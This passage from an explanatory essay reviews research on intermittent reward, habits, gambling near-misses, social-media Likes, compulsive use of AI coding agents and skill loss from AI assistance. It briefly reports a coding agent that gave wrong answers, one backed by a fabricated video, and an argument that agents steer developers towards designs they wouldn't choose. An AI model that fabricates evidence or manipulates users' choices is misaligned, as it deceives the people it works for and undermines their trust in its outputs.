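| 70% | 8 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| 30% | 19 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

After the wins stopped, people who had won less often kept playing two to four times as long as those who had won more often. While wins were still coming, however, people gambled more on the machine that paid more often.

A difference in practice weakens the comparison. With these payments, winning £10 takes an average of about 76 gambles on the generous machine and about 256 on the other. The second group had so gambled for much longer before the wins stopped, which could explain some of their persistence. The researchers also excluded three people from the group with rare wins and long pauses because they quit almost as soon as they reached £10.

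Both machines paid at random, so this experiment tested the effect of how often people won, not how predictably they won. To test predictability, a researcher could compare a machine that pays on every third play with one that pays on a random third of plays.

### When beliefs matter more than the schedule

Instructions can affect people's behaviour more than the reward schedule does. In a 1966 experiment, Arnold Kaufman, Alan Baron and Rosemarie Kopp put people on the same variable-interval schedule but told them different things about it. Those who believed that rewards depended on how many times they responded worked much faster than those who believed that rewards came at fixed times.

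Adults also often don't show the animal pattern on fixed-interval schedules, even without misleading instructions. Many respond quickly throughout, while others count the seconds and press once when the reward is due. In 1983, Fergus Lowe and colleagues found that babies too young to talk behaved more like other animals, pausing after a reward and then speeding up as the next one approached. One explanation is that adults describe the task to themselves and then follow their own description, even when it is wrong.

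Beliefs can speed up extinction too. In a 1937 experiment by Stuart Cook and Robert Harris, people learned to expect an electric shock after a signal. When the experimenters told them that no more shocks would come, their physical reaction to the signal immediately dropped sharply, without the series of trials without shocks that an animal would need.

In the printer example, the user who saw a 1% chance of a permanent fault raised her estimate to 15% after ten failures. If a colleague had told her the printer was probably worn out, she might have started at 20%, and the same failures would have raised her estimate to 82%. A gambler who thinks a machine is "due" to pay makes the opposite adjustment, treating a run of losses as a reason to continue. Two people on an identical schedule can therefore persist for very different lengths of time, and neither pattern has to come from automatic conditioning.

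### Do repeated rewards create habits?

A person may keep doing something because she still wants the result, or because a situation prompts the action automatically. Researchers usually tell these apart with a devaluation test. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. If the rat presses just as much, they conclude that pressing has become a habit. Long training can make rats press out of habit. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues found in 1983 that interval schedules produced habits more readily than ratio schedules. This may be because extra presses bring so little extra food on an interval schedule that the rat loses track of the connection between pressing and food.

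Researchers have had difficulty reproducing in people the finding that extra training makes a response more likely to continue after its reward is no longer wanted. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found that more repetition didn't increase habitual responding. People did report that a repeated action felt more automatic, and those who reported this made more slips.

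Researchers have tried another test for habits, in which responding starts to prevent a reward instead of producing it. Someone acting out of habit should be slow to stop. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) found that this test didn't detect habits either.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers may mistake deliberate actions for habits if they haven't made the reward unattractive enough. For example, a person who has eaten plenty of crisps may keep pressing a button for more because she still quite likes them.

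People still form habits despite these results, and most can think of a time when they set off for work on a day off. Laboratory training lasts hours or days, while everyday habits can have months or years to develop, and *Investigating habits in humans* suggests that much longer practice may be needed. But the failures to produce habits in the laboratory make it hard to claim that a particular reward schedule turns deliberate use into compulsion after a few sessions, because nobody has reliably shown this even for simple button presses, where researchers control almost everything.

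### What gambling can show

Gambling is the most common example of people persisting when rewards are irregular. A traditional three-reel slot machine pays on about 9% of plays, according to James and colleagues, and people keep playing through long losing runs. They also describe a 2012 study by Horsley and colleagues, in which frequent gamblers took longer than occasional ones to stop responding after being rewarded only some of the time. The comparison doesn't show whether years of gambling made them more persistent or persistent people are more likely to become frequent gamblers.

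Gambling also differs from a laboratory schedule in ways that could explain some of the persistence. A player may hope for a life-changing prize, enjoy the noise and lights, or believe that her luck must turn. Casino machines take money from players on average from the start, whereas many experiments let people win overall. On James and colleagues' less generous machine, players gained about 4p per gamble until the wins stopped, so they had good reason to continue.

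Studying near misses is a more specific way to test how a game affects persistence. These are losses that look almost like wins, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. In 1953 Skinner suggested that near misses could reinforce gambling, since players had often seen some of the same symbols when they won. On this view, seeing two cherries would become a small reward even though the casino pays nothing.

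Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed the evidence and found it much weaker than its reputation. Near misses can make people say they want to play more, and they affect heart rate and brain activity, but few studies had measured whether people actually gamble for longer. The best-known positive results had problems:

- Kassinove and Schare gave groups near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of plays. After wins and near misses stopped, the 30% group played longest, with an average of 10.3 more plays against 5.9 and 6.7. But the results varied so much within each group that a few very persistent players could have produced the difference.
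- Cote and colleagues found that people continued longer when near misses kept appearing. In their training phase, however, a near miss came before every win, and 9 of the 12 near misses led to a win on the next play. Players were right to take a near miss as a good sign, which it isn't on a real machine.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own experiments. They recruited 296 students to play a three-reel game in which each play cost 5 cents and a fifth of plays paid 40 cents. After 300 plays, the researchers replaced all the wins with losses. Half the players saw near misses, in which the first two circles lit up in the winning colour. The others saw losses in which the last two did, so the first circle had already ruled out a win. Among the 178 people who got that far, near misses made no significant difference to how long they kept playing. The data favoured no effect by about 2.4 to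 1, which is weak evidence. Two similar experiments, each with eight pigeons, found no clear effect either.

In another of their experiments, pigeons learned that a coloured light predicted food and began pecking at it. Yet once the food stopped, seeing the light didn't make them work for longer. If even a reliable signal of food has no effect in this kind of test, the test may be too insensitive to detect a near-miss effect. The usual claim about near misses therefore lacks good support, though the experiments don't rule it out.

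### How Likes affect posting

Social media gives researchers a record of rewarded behaviour outside the laboratory over months or years. Lindström and colleagues used such records to test whether people space their posts as an animal might space its lever presses. They report a total of 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 users, although their datasets add up to about 4,000 fewer posts. About 850,000 posts came from Instagram users who had entered a photography contest, and the rest came from forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

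Their model treats every post as a response and the Likes as its reward. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing Likes that the user could have been collecting. If τ is the time since the last post, C is the user's sensitivity to effort and R̄ is her running estimate of her average net reward, then

net reward = Likes − C / τ − R̄ × τ

The sum of the two costs is smallest when the gap between posts is τ = √(C / R̄). Suppose C is 16 and τ is in days. A user whose average reward is 4 does best to post every two days, and one whose average is 16 does best to post daily. Users in the model adjust their gaps by trial and error rather than calculating the best one. If a user waits longer than last time and the net reward is lower than she expected, she shortens the next gap. After every post, she also uses the difference between the actual and expected reward, called the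 prediction error, to update her estimate of the average reward.

For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model described the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Gaps between Instagram posts were 18% (about eight hours) shorter when a user's estimated reward rate was high. On the forums, they were 8% shorter for men's fashion, 16% for women's fashion and 18% for gardening. Past Likes also helped predict the next gap after the researchers accounted for earlier gaps. However, one group of users hardly responded to Likes. Instagram users with more followers seemed to value each extra Like less.

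Records like these can't establish that the Likes caused the faster posting. Someone on holiday may have more to post and also take better photographs, which receive more Likes. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post funny images whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The Likes they received seemed to come from other participants, but the researchers controlled them. Each post got between 0 and 9 Likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they were getting fewer Likes.

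This is good evidence that more Likes make people post sooner, at least over 25 minutes, but not that unpredictable Likes do. The researchers drew the number of Likes at random in both halves, with the same spread, and changed only the average, from 4.5 to 14.5. The model also predicts shorter gaps between posts at higher reward rates on both ratio and interval schedules, so the results don't show that Likes follow a variable-ratio schedule, or that people would post less if Likes were regular. *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* has the same limitation, because its experiment also compares high and low rewards.

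### Are frequent users less sensitive to reward?

*Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior* (Anderson and Wood, 2023) compared habitual and occasional posters on social media and found that reactions and comments had less influence on the habitual ones. This suggests that rewards matter while someone is starting to use a site, and that later the sight of the app or a spare moment is enough to prompt a post.

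A change to the site should disrupt habitual users most, because it removes the familiar prompts. Anderson and Wood (2021) found that Facebook's 2008 redesign reduced posting only among frequent, habitual users. But those users had also become skilled with the old design, so some may have posted less because they had to learn the new layout.

In a 2023 study of how people share news, Wood, Anderson and Gizem Ceylan found that people with strong sharing habits distinguished less between true and false headlines than people with weaker habits did. But they also found that rewarding accuracy could encourage a habit of sharing true headlines, so even habitual sharing seems to depend partly on what a site has rewarded in the past.

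Turner and colleagues found more mixed evidence. Their model, which combines reward learning with habit, described Twitter posts better than Lindström and colleagues' model did. They measured habit as the tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of Likes, and it correlated only weakly with frequent posting (about 0.11). Frequent posters didn't learn from Likes at a lower rate overall. But in a version of the model that separated responses to more and fewer Likes than expected, they reacted less to getting fewer.

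Steady posting isn't necessarily automatic. Someone who deliberately posts a photograph of her garden every morning would look habitual in this model. A long-standing user may also respond less to a bad day because she has hundreds of earlier posts to judge by. To separate these explanations, researchers would need something like a devaluation test for social media, to check whether people keep posting after they stop wanting what it brings.

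### Does unpredictability itself keep people coming back?

Almost any human interaction provides rewards irregularly. A friend's jokes, for example, are only sometimes funny. People often compare social media, and now AI assistants, to slot machines because their rewards are also irregular. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out that there is no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms follow a variable-ratio schedule, and that showing this would require design information that companies haven't published.

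People who expect more Likes seem to check social media slightly more often. *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* found a correlation of 0.18 between the number of Likes people expected on a typical post and how often they checked. Expected Likes had almost no relationship with time spent or with problematic use. These results again concern the amount of reward rather than its intermittency, and people with more friends online may both expect more Likes and check more often.

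A direct test would keep the average reward the same and change only its regularity. A version of Lindström and colleagues' experiment could give one group exactly five Likes for every post and another group between zero and ten, averaging five. If irregularity matters, the second group should post more often, or keep posting longer after the Likes stop. *Neural Reward Processing in Digital Addiction* proposes a similar experiment with phone notifications, delivered at fixed or variable intervals.

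In a 2019 field experiment by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues, some people received their phone notifications as usual for two weeks, while others received them in batches at set times or not at all. Those who got three batches a day reported feeling less stressed and more in control than those who got them as usual, whereas people who got none felt more anxious about missing something. This suggests that predictable delivery can be easier to live with, but the benefit may have come from being interrupted far less often.

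## Does using an AI assistant work like playing a slot machine?

Programmers often compare coding agents to slot machines. A developer types a sentence, the agent works for a few seconds or minutes, and the result might be a finished feature or a mess. Either way, another prompt takes almost no effort. LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge: "You pull a lever with each prompt, and get random rewards."

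*Some thoughts on LLM coding* calls these hit-and-miss results a variable reward schedule and says this makes the tools addictive. *Your coding agent is a slot machine* adds that programmers used to wait hours or days to see an idea work, which limited how much they could binge, and that they may now wait 30 seconds.

The slot-machine claim implies that people keep prompting partly because they can't tell which prompt will get a good answer, not just because prompting is quick, easy and enjoyable. If the claim is right, making answers more predictable without changing their average quality would lead people to prompt less.

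### How far does the comparison hold?

Slot machines and coding agents both give rewards only after the user acts. But most plays on a slot machine pay nothing, while an agent nearly always produces something. White, in *The lever and the enter key*, therefore describes prompting as continuous reinforcement combined with variable quality. Every prompt brings new code, and some prompts also bring a working solution. White argues that this mixture should be more reinforcing than either part alone, but offers no data beyond personal experience.

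Watching code stream in may not be much of a reward. In *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 20 videos about vibe coding, which means building software mainly by telling an AI what to make. Many of the people in the videos found it frustrating to wait for the next output.

Skill also matters more than it does in a casino. Chou and colleagues saw people make small changes, run automatic tests and keep old versions so that they could undo a bad result. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that 9 of the 13 experienced developers observed in the study carefully reviewed every change. Reviewing affects which of the agent's answers end up in the program, though it doesn't make the next answer better. But Thomas argues in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) that agents give people a false sense of control, partly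 by offering choices that lead them towards designs they wouldn't have picked themselves. Developers may well improve their chances of a good result but overestimate by how much.

An agent's result can also be useful in itself. Anthropic's guide to how its staff use Claude Code, its coding agent, includes a tip from its data scientists: "Treat it like a slot machine." They save their work, let the agent run for 30 minutes, then either accept the result or start again. They say that starting over often has a higher success rate than trying to fix the agent's mistakes.

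This can be a good bet. Suppose a tedious job takes two hours by hand, each attempt with the agent takes five minutes of the developer's attention, and a third of attempts succeed. Then

average attention per success = attention per attempt / chance of success = 5 / (1/3) = 15 minutes

so she saves an hour and three quarters on average. Unlike a casino player, she has good reason to try again after a failure. The sum assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, though. If the agent lacks some information that the job requires, it might fail every time, and another attempt would only waste more of her time.

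The output can also turn out to be worthless. Thomas quotes the developer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months prompting Claude excessively and felt great about tools that he then hardly used or that didn't work as he expected. She compares this to "losses disguised as wins" on slot machines, where a player bets 20 cents, gets 15 back and hears celebratory noises.

Losses are harder to count for a developer using an AI assistant than for a slot machine player, who can see how much money is left. The developer's losses include time, which the developers in METR's study misjudged, and bugs that may not appear for months. *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from DAPLab at Columbia University, describes hidden bugs and silent failures in software built with these agents.

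Seeing the cost may reduce the urge to continue. Tech Trenches' *The Slot Machine That Codes* describes a developer, Ed Andersen, who lost the urge to write code after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot changed its billing. He described watching money leave his account each time he asked the machine to think. This is one anecdote, and the price itself may have deterred him more than seeing the running total.

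### Where does the unpredictability come from?

Models make mistakes, and users often can't tell in advance which tasks will go wrong. *FlowCheck* (2026) gave the same scripted prompts to three coding systems, which each built four small applications in four stages. It found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every system and every application. But users can predict some mistakes. A developer who knows that her agent always mishandles time zones isn't gambling when she asks it to fix a calendar.

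Random sampling also makes an assistant's results vary. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the product usually picks at random among the likelier ones. The same prompt can produce working code once and broken code the next time. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 84% after two attempts and 94% after three. Repeating an unchanged prompt is the part of using an assistant that most resembles playing a slot machine. Some people in Chou and colleagues' videos compared debugging with an AI to throwing dice.

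Designers can also deliberately space out rewards. *Translating Behavioral Theory into Technological Interventions* (2020) describes a health app that gave people virtual fish for reporting information related to substance use. The app's designers considered a variable schedule but chose a fixed one with frequent rewards, because people learn a new behaviour faster that way and might not value the fish much. *Attention is all they need* (2024) argues that social media platforms exploit irregular rewards, for example when an algorithm affects how many people see each post.

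An assistant would have a designed reward schedule only if a company made it withhold good answers to keep people prompting, and there seems to be no public evidence that any company does this. Thomas argues that companies engineer both slot machines and language models to maximise people's psychological reaction, since developers train the models to give answers that people like. However, this training rewards a model for pleasing people every time, which should make users' rewards more regular. Companies that charge by use earn money from failed attempts, but risk losing frustrated customers to a competitor.

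Irregular rewards can affect behaviour even if nobody planned them, as they do when an animal searches for food. Whether they were planned matters more for deciding what to change. A company could stop using a reward schedule it designed, but it can't as easily remove the irregularity caused by its model's errors.

### What should happen as agents improve?

If unpredictability keeps people prompting, a more reliable agent should eventually have a weaker hold on them. Suppose a developer has learned that her agent succeeds with probability p. A success is then better than she expected by 1 − p, and a failure is worse by p. On average, the size of the surprise is

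p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

| Agent's success rate | Average surprise |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.02 |

Raising the agent's success rate from 20% to 50% would therefore strengthen the effect, while further improvement would weaken it. But people may respond to a better agent by giving it harder work. A developer who used to ask for single functions might start asking for whole applications, and the agent's success rate could fall back to 50%. The effect should then persist in people who always work near the agent's limits and fade in those who keep giving it the same routine jobs.

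If people use agents because they are productive, they should use them more as the agents become more reliable. Several first-person accounts fit this explanation better than the slot machine one. Yegge wrote that the better you get at coding with AI, the more you want to use it. In LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026), the software founder Bhavin Sheth says it is easy to lose track of time "especially when things are working". Another founder, Naz Avo, started skipping sleep after Anthropic released a new product and a new model. Researchers could test the two explanations by following people who do the same routine work before and after an upgrade.

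### What evidence is there?

Quentin Rousseau, a co-founder of the software company Rootly, described watching Claude Code rewrite part of a program at 2:47 a.m. He had no deadline but couldn't stop. According to News Anyway's *AI Coding Addiction Drives Developer Burnout, Survey Finds* (2026), he couldn't sleep for months after switching to coding agents, and a doctor eventually prescribed medication. LeadDev's reporter spoke to nearly a dozen developers who described a slot-machine effect, including a security architect who sometimes napped in his car during the working day. These accounts are good evidence that some people find it hard to stop, but people can't easily tell whether they kept going because the rewards were irregular. Essays such as Thomas's and White's explain how irregular rewards might have this effect, but they don't test it.

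Rousseau's experience may be fairly common. News Anyway reports a July 2026 survey by Coddy Tech of 305 developers who used AI coding tools at least weekly. 80% said their use had felt more like dependence than an advantage, 43% kept coding with AI after hours when they had meant to stop, and 32% had put off sleep. TecnoAndroid's *AI coding, l’80% degli sviluppatori parla di dipendenza* notes that Coddy Tech is a programming-education company. The figures are self-reported, and programmers also stayed up late before coding agents existed, so we can't tell what AI changed without a comparison with earlier habits. The survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is, and it doesn't test the cause.

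Records of working hours don't rely on self-report. LeadDev cites the analytics firm Multitudes, which tracked more than 500 developers and found that those using AI made 19.6% more "out-of-hour commits", meaning code submitted outside their usual schedule. But if AI helps people make more commits at all hours, this number could rise without anyone working longer. LeadDev also cites ActivTrak data on 163,638 employees, in which productive hours rose 46% on Saturdays and 58% on Sundays, increases attributed to AI. These employees weren't all developers, and LeadDev says it isn't clear how much of the change comes from the technology rather than business and culture. The records provide moderate evidence that work is spreading into people's free time, but almost no evidence about irregular rewards.

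Research on compulsive chatbot use points to a different mechanism. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examined accounts of people absorbed in role-play, artificial companions or endless questions. Some neglected everyday tasks or tried to quit and failed. The paper mainly attributes this to chatbots giving people exactly what they want with minimal effort, which is more like a machine that pays out every time than a slot machine. Such accounts can suggest an explanation, but they can't establish it or show how common the problem is.

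In a small experiment reported in *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) had 11 students program for 20 minutes with a chat assistant and 20 minutes with an agent. The researchers recorded electrical brain activity at the front of the head, where relatively greater activity on the left is a sign of motivation to approach something. With the agent, the balance between left and right stayed near neutral, even when students worked on their own projects. It leaned strongly to one side in 5% of two-second intervals with the agent, compared with 21% with the chat assistant.

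This doesn't fit well with the popular idea that each prompt to an agent brings a rush of dopamine. But the recordings were noisy, and only three students provided usable ones from working with the agent on their own project. The students worked in short, daytime-style laboratory sessions and weren't chosen for having trouble stopping. Schutz and colleagues also didn't vary how predictable the answers were, so their results are at most a weak reason to doubt the idea.

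No published study seems to have tested the effect of unpredictability alone by varying how predictable an assistant's answers are while keeping their average quality the same. White also says that primary research hasn't yet established the slot machine analogy.

### What else could explain long sessions?

Real productivity gains could explain many cases of heavy use. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking an agent to find the change that had introduced a bug. It gave several wrong answers, one supported by a fabricated video, before finding the right change. The process still saved him a lot of time, and he began using agents more and more. This fits the slot-machine explanation, in which a late success after several failures encourages further use, but it also fits the explanation that people use tools that save them time.

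Agents also remove natural places to stop. Sheth says he used to stop when he got stuck, but now he keeps going. Prompting takes so little effort that people can fit it into what were once breaks. LeadDev describes research at a technology company where workers sent prompts during lunch and just before leaving their desks. Fawzy (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, reviewed 518 first-hand accounts and concluded that vibe coding makes it easier to start and speeds up early versions but reduces reliability.

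Novelty and pressure probably contribute too. Doug Sims, an engineer at Paramount, compares the new possibilities to being a child in a sweet shop and expects the ill effects to ease as the excitement fades. In the Coddy Tech survey, 74% of respondents thought that heavy AI use made a raise or promotion more likely. Avo felt he was wasting potential if he went to bed without using up his daily limits. After a couple of months he began closing his laptop at 6 p.m., and he says his work improved.

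### An experiment to test predictability

Researchers could give people a long series of small programs, each with ten faults. For each program, a participant would either press a button to send it to an assistant or fix it by hand. They would earn the same amount for every fault fixed. After the assistant's attempt, the participant would move on to the next program. The researchers would control how many faults the assistant fixes.

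| Group | Faults fixed in each program | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 every time | 5 |
| Alternating | 10, then 0, then 10 again | 5 |
| Random | 10 or 0, with equal chances | 5 |

For several weeks, the assistant is equally productive and equally easy to use in every group, and nobody has a deadline. Then, when the novelty should have worn off, the assistant stops fixing anything, and the researchers count how many more programs people send to it before they switch to working by hand. If the random group persists longer than the alternating group, the likely reason is unpredictability. A difference between the steady and alternating groups would show the effect of all-or-nothing results.

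People in the random group would also take longer to notice that the assistant had stopped working, whereas two failures in a row would be a clear sign to those in the alternating group. The researchers should therefore tell half of each group as soon as the assistant stops working. If the random group persists longer only when nobody tells them, they are probably waiting for enough evidence to give up. If they keep pressing the button after being told, habit or compulsion is a more likely explanation.

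To test the role of effort, the researchers could make some people in each group type a detailed request instead of pressing a button. If people in every group send far fewer programs to the assistant when they have to type, ease of use is an important part of its appeal. The researchers could also let everyone keep using a working assistant after the paid session ends, to see whether unpredictable answers make people continue when they are free to leave.

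## Does ready help leave people less able to work alone?

When an assistant stops working, how well the people who relied on it manage alone depends on what they learned or forgot while they had help. A beginner may never have learned the skill, and an expert may have lost some of it through lack of practice. Researchers test this by taking the assistant away and measuring how well people perform without it.

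Work done with an assistant is a poor guide to how well someone can work alone, as Ruth found in Friday's test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that large-scale records of AI use have a similar weakness, because they mostly show people using skills they already have and rarely show whether they are building new ones.

### How could help weaken a skill?

The simplest explanation is lost practice. People learn to solve equations by solving them, and mistakes help, because someone who has hunted for a missing minus sign knows where to look next time. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call challenges that slow people down while they practise but help them remember later "desirable difficulties". Recalling an answer instead of rereading it is one example. An assistant that supplies the answer removes the difficulty, but this matters only if the student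 would otherwise have done the work. Someone who was about to give up loses no practice by asking for a hint, and may gain some.

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce mental work, as people do when they write a shopping list. It can help someone learn if it removes work that isn't the point of the exercise. A calculator lets a pupil concentrate on which numbers to multiply, but a pupil who is still learning to multiply needs to do the multiplication herself. A chatbot can both choose the numbers and multiply them, so it is easier for a pupil to hand over the part she needs to practise.

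Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two more mechanisms. One is that people get used to quick answers, so working alone starts to feel slow. The prediction-error rule illustrates how this could happen. Suppose Ruth expects an algebra problem to take 6 minutes because that is how long it takes her by hand. The assistant then answers three problems in half a minute each. With a learning rate of 0.3, her expectation falls to 4.4 minutes, then 3.2, then 2.4. The next problem she does by hand still takes 6 minutes, but that is now two and a half times as long as she expected, so she may be more tempted to stop.

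The other mechanism is that people who always have help don't find out what they can do without it. They might give up on a problem they could have solved. They might also walk into an exam believing they understand a topic, because every answer the assistant gave made sense when they read it.

These explanations differ on how long the harm should last. Lost practice leaves a gap until the person practises, while a shifted expectation should fade quickly, since by the same rule three problems done by hand would bring Ruth's expected time back up to 4.8 minutes. Testing people moments after removing the assistant can't distinguish between the two explanations.

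### What happens when an assistant disappears after ten minutes?

Liu and colleagues ran three online experiments with adults in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty and then took a test of three more. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, while the control group worked alone throughout. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar disappeared without warning before the test. Participants in both groups could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

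People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the test problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

The 17-point gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. Someone weak at fractions could reach that threshold by copying from the assistant but not by working alone. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the control group. If everyone excluded had got all three test problems wrong, including them would eliminate the gap, with averages of about 55% for the AI group and 54% for the control group. If they had solved a third of the test problems, the averages would be 56% and 63%.

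The second experiment dealt with this problem. Participants did three easy fraction problems before anyone had help, and the researchers excluded only people who failed the attention check or got all three wrong. They lost 12% of one group and 13% of the other, which left 585 people. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked examples they had already seen, and it too disappeared before the test. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. This 6-point gap is close to the 7-point gap in the first experiment after the milder correction. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

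In the third experiment, 168 people answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts. Those who had used the assistant for five questions got 76% of the next three right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time, so some of the skips were guesses.

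The evidence that people give up more is weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems, because skipping rose clearly only in the first experiment, where the exclusions had left unequal groups, and in the third, which was the smallest. The two measures also overlap, since a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In the second experiment, as much as half of the gap in solved problems could come from people giving up rather than getting their sums wrong.

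Liu and colleagues then asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they used it mainly for direct answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task from the beginning, so the kind of help they got may not explain the difference.

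The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the assistant at all, so they practised much as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the test problems against the control group's 77%. These participants were probably better at fractions or more determined, even though the three easy problems at the start showed no significant difference between the groups. Similar hidden differences could explain part of the gap between answer-seekers and hint-seekers.

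All three tests came immediately after a session of 10 to 15 minutes. Irritation at losing the help may explain some of the drop in unaided performance. Participants received a fixed payment and had nothing at stake, so they had little reason to push through irritation. Nobody tested them again the next day, so the drop might last for minutes or for much longer.

### Do people learn less when an assistant helps?

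Most adults in those experiments had learned fractions years earlier. The stakes are higher for people still learning a topic. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested this in a large Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

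KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* describes a study in which three groups of students practised in different ways and then took a test without AI. One group used textbooks and notes, another used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. Students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group and scored about the same on the test. These percentages are relative, so if the textbook group averaged 60 marks, a 17% drop would mean about 50.

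The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but they didn't produce any extra learning that students could use alone, even though the number of correct practice answers more than doubled. A school that judged GPT Tutor by the practice sessions would have thought it was very effective.

The two chatbots differed in more than their willingness to give answers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* notes that GPT Tutor included input from teachers, which may have made its help more accurate or better suited to the lesson. The experiment shows that GPT Tutor as a whole avoided the harm, but not how much the hints contributed.

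Bastani and colleagues found that students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, even though they had, and students with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the test. This fits the idea that constant help makes it harder for people to judge their own ability.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 adults who write code, most of them freelance or professional developers. Both researchers did the work at or with Anthropic. The participants all knew Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

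The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the control group on the 27-point quiz, even though four people in the control group ran out of time on the second program. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, because some of them spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding bugs. This fits the idea that the AI group missed out on practice, since the control group had run into more errors and had to fix them by themselves. The control group also felt that they had learned more, so people can sometimes tell when help has reduced their learning.

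Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
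| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The contrast between the top and fourth rows is interesting because both groups let the assistant write the code, but the top row covers only two people. As with the hint-seekers, nobody assigned participants to these patterns, and people who ask follow-up questions may well do better on quizzes anyway.

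In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told to work without AI on one recruitment site used it anyway, which is a problem for the whole field. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another site, where they could check screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside help and required answers as fractions to discourage calculators, but some people may still have cheated. If more people cheated in the control group, the harm from AI would look larger than it was.

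The studies so far tested people within minutes or hours, but Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited about 45 days. He gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI, randomly assigning them to work either with ChatGPT or with only notes, books and ordinary web searches. Of these students, 85 took the later surprise test, and those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right, against 68.5% for the others.

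The ChatGPT group also studied for less time, 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap in scores shrank from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65. So a good part of the loss may have come from stopping sooner, which a convenient tool makes easy, and the rest from what happened while they were studying.

Barcaui didn't test students straight after their talks, so the study can't show whether the ChatGPT group learned less or forgot faster. His forgetting curves start at 100% for both groups only because he assumed they did. He also didn't monitor whether the other group avoided AI. The test covered all the topics, but each student had prepared a talk on only one, so it partly measured what students knew from elsewhere. Random assignment should balance that knowledge between the groups on average, but differences between students still add noise to a comparison of 43 people with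 42.

In a 2025 study from the MIT Media Lab, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record brain activity while people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. They reported weaker connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. Only 18 of the 54 participants came back for the session in which people swapped conditions, and the study was an unreviewed preprint when newspapers covered it. People who do less of the writing would be expected to show less brain activity, so the finding isn't evidence that they have lost an ability.

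### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

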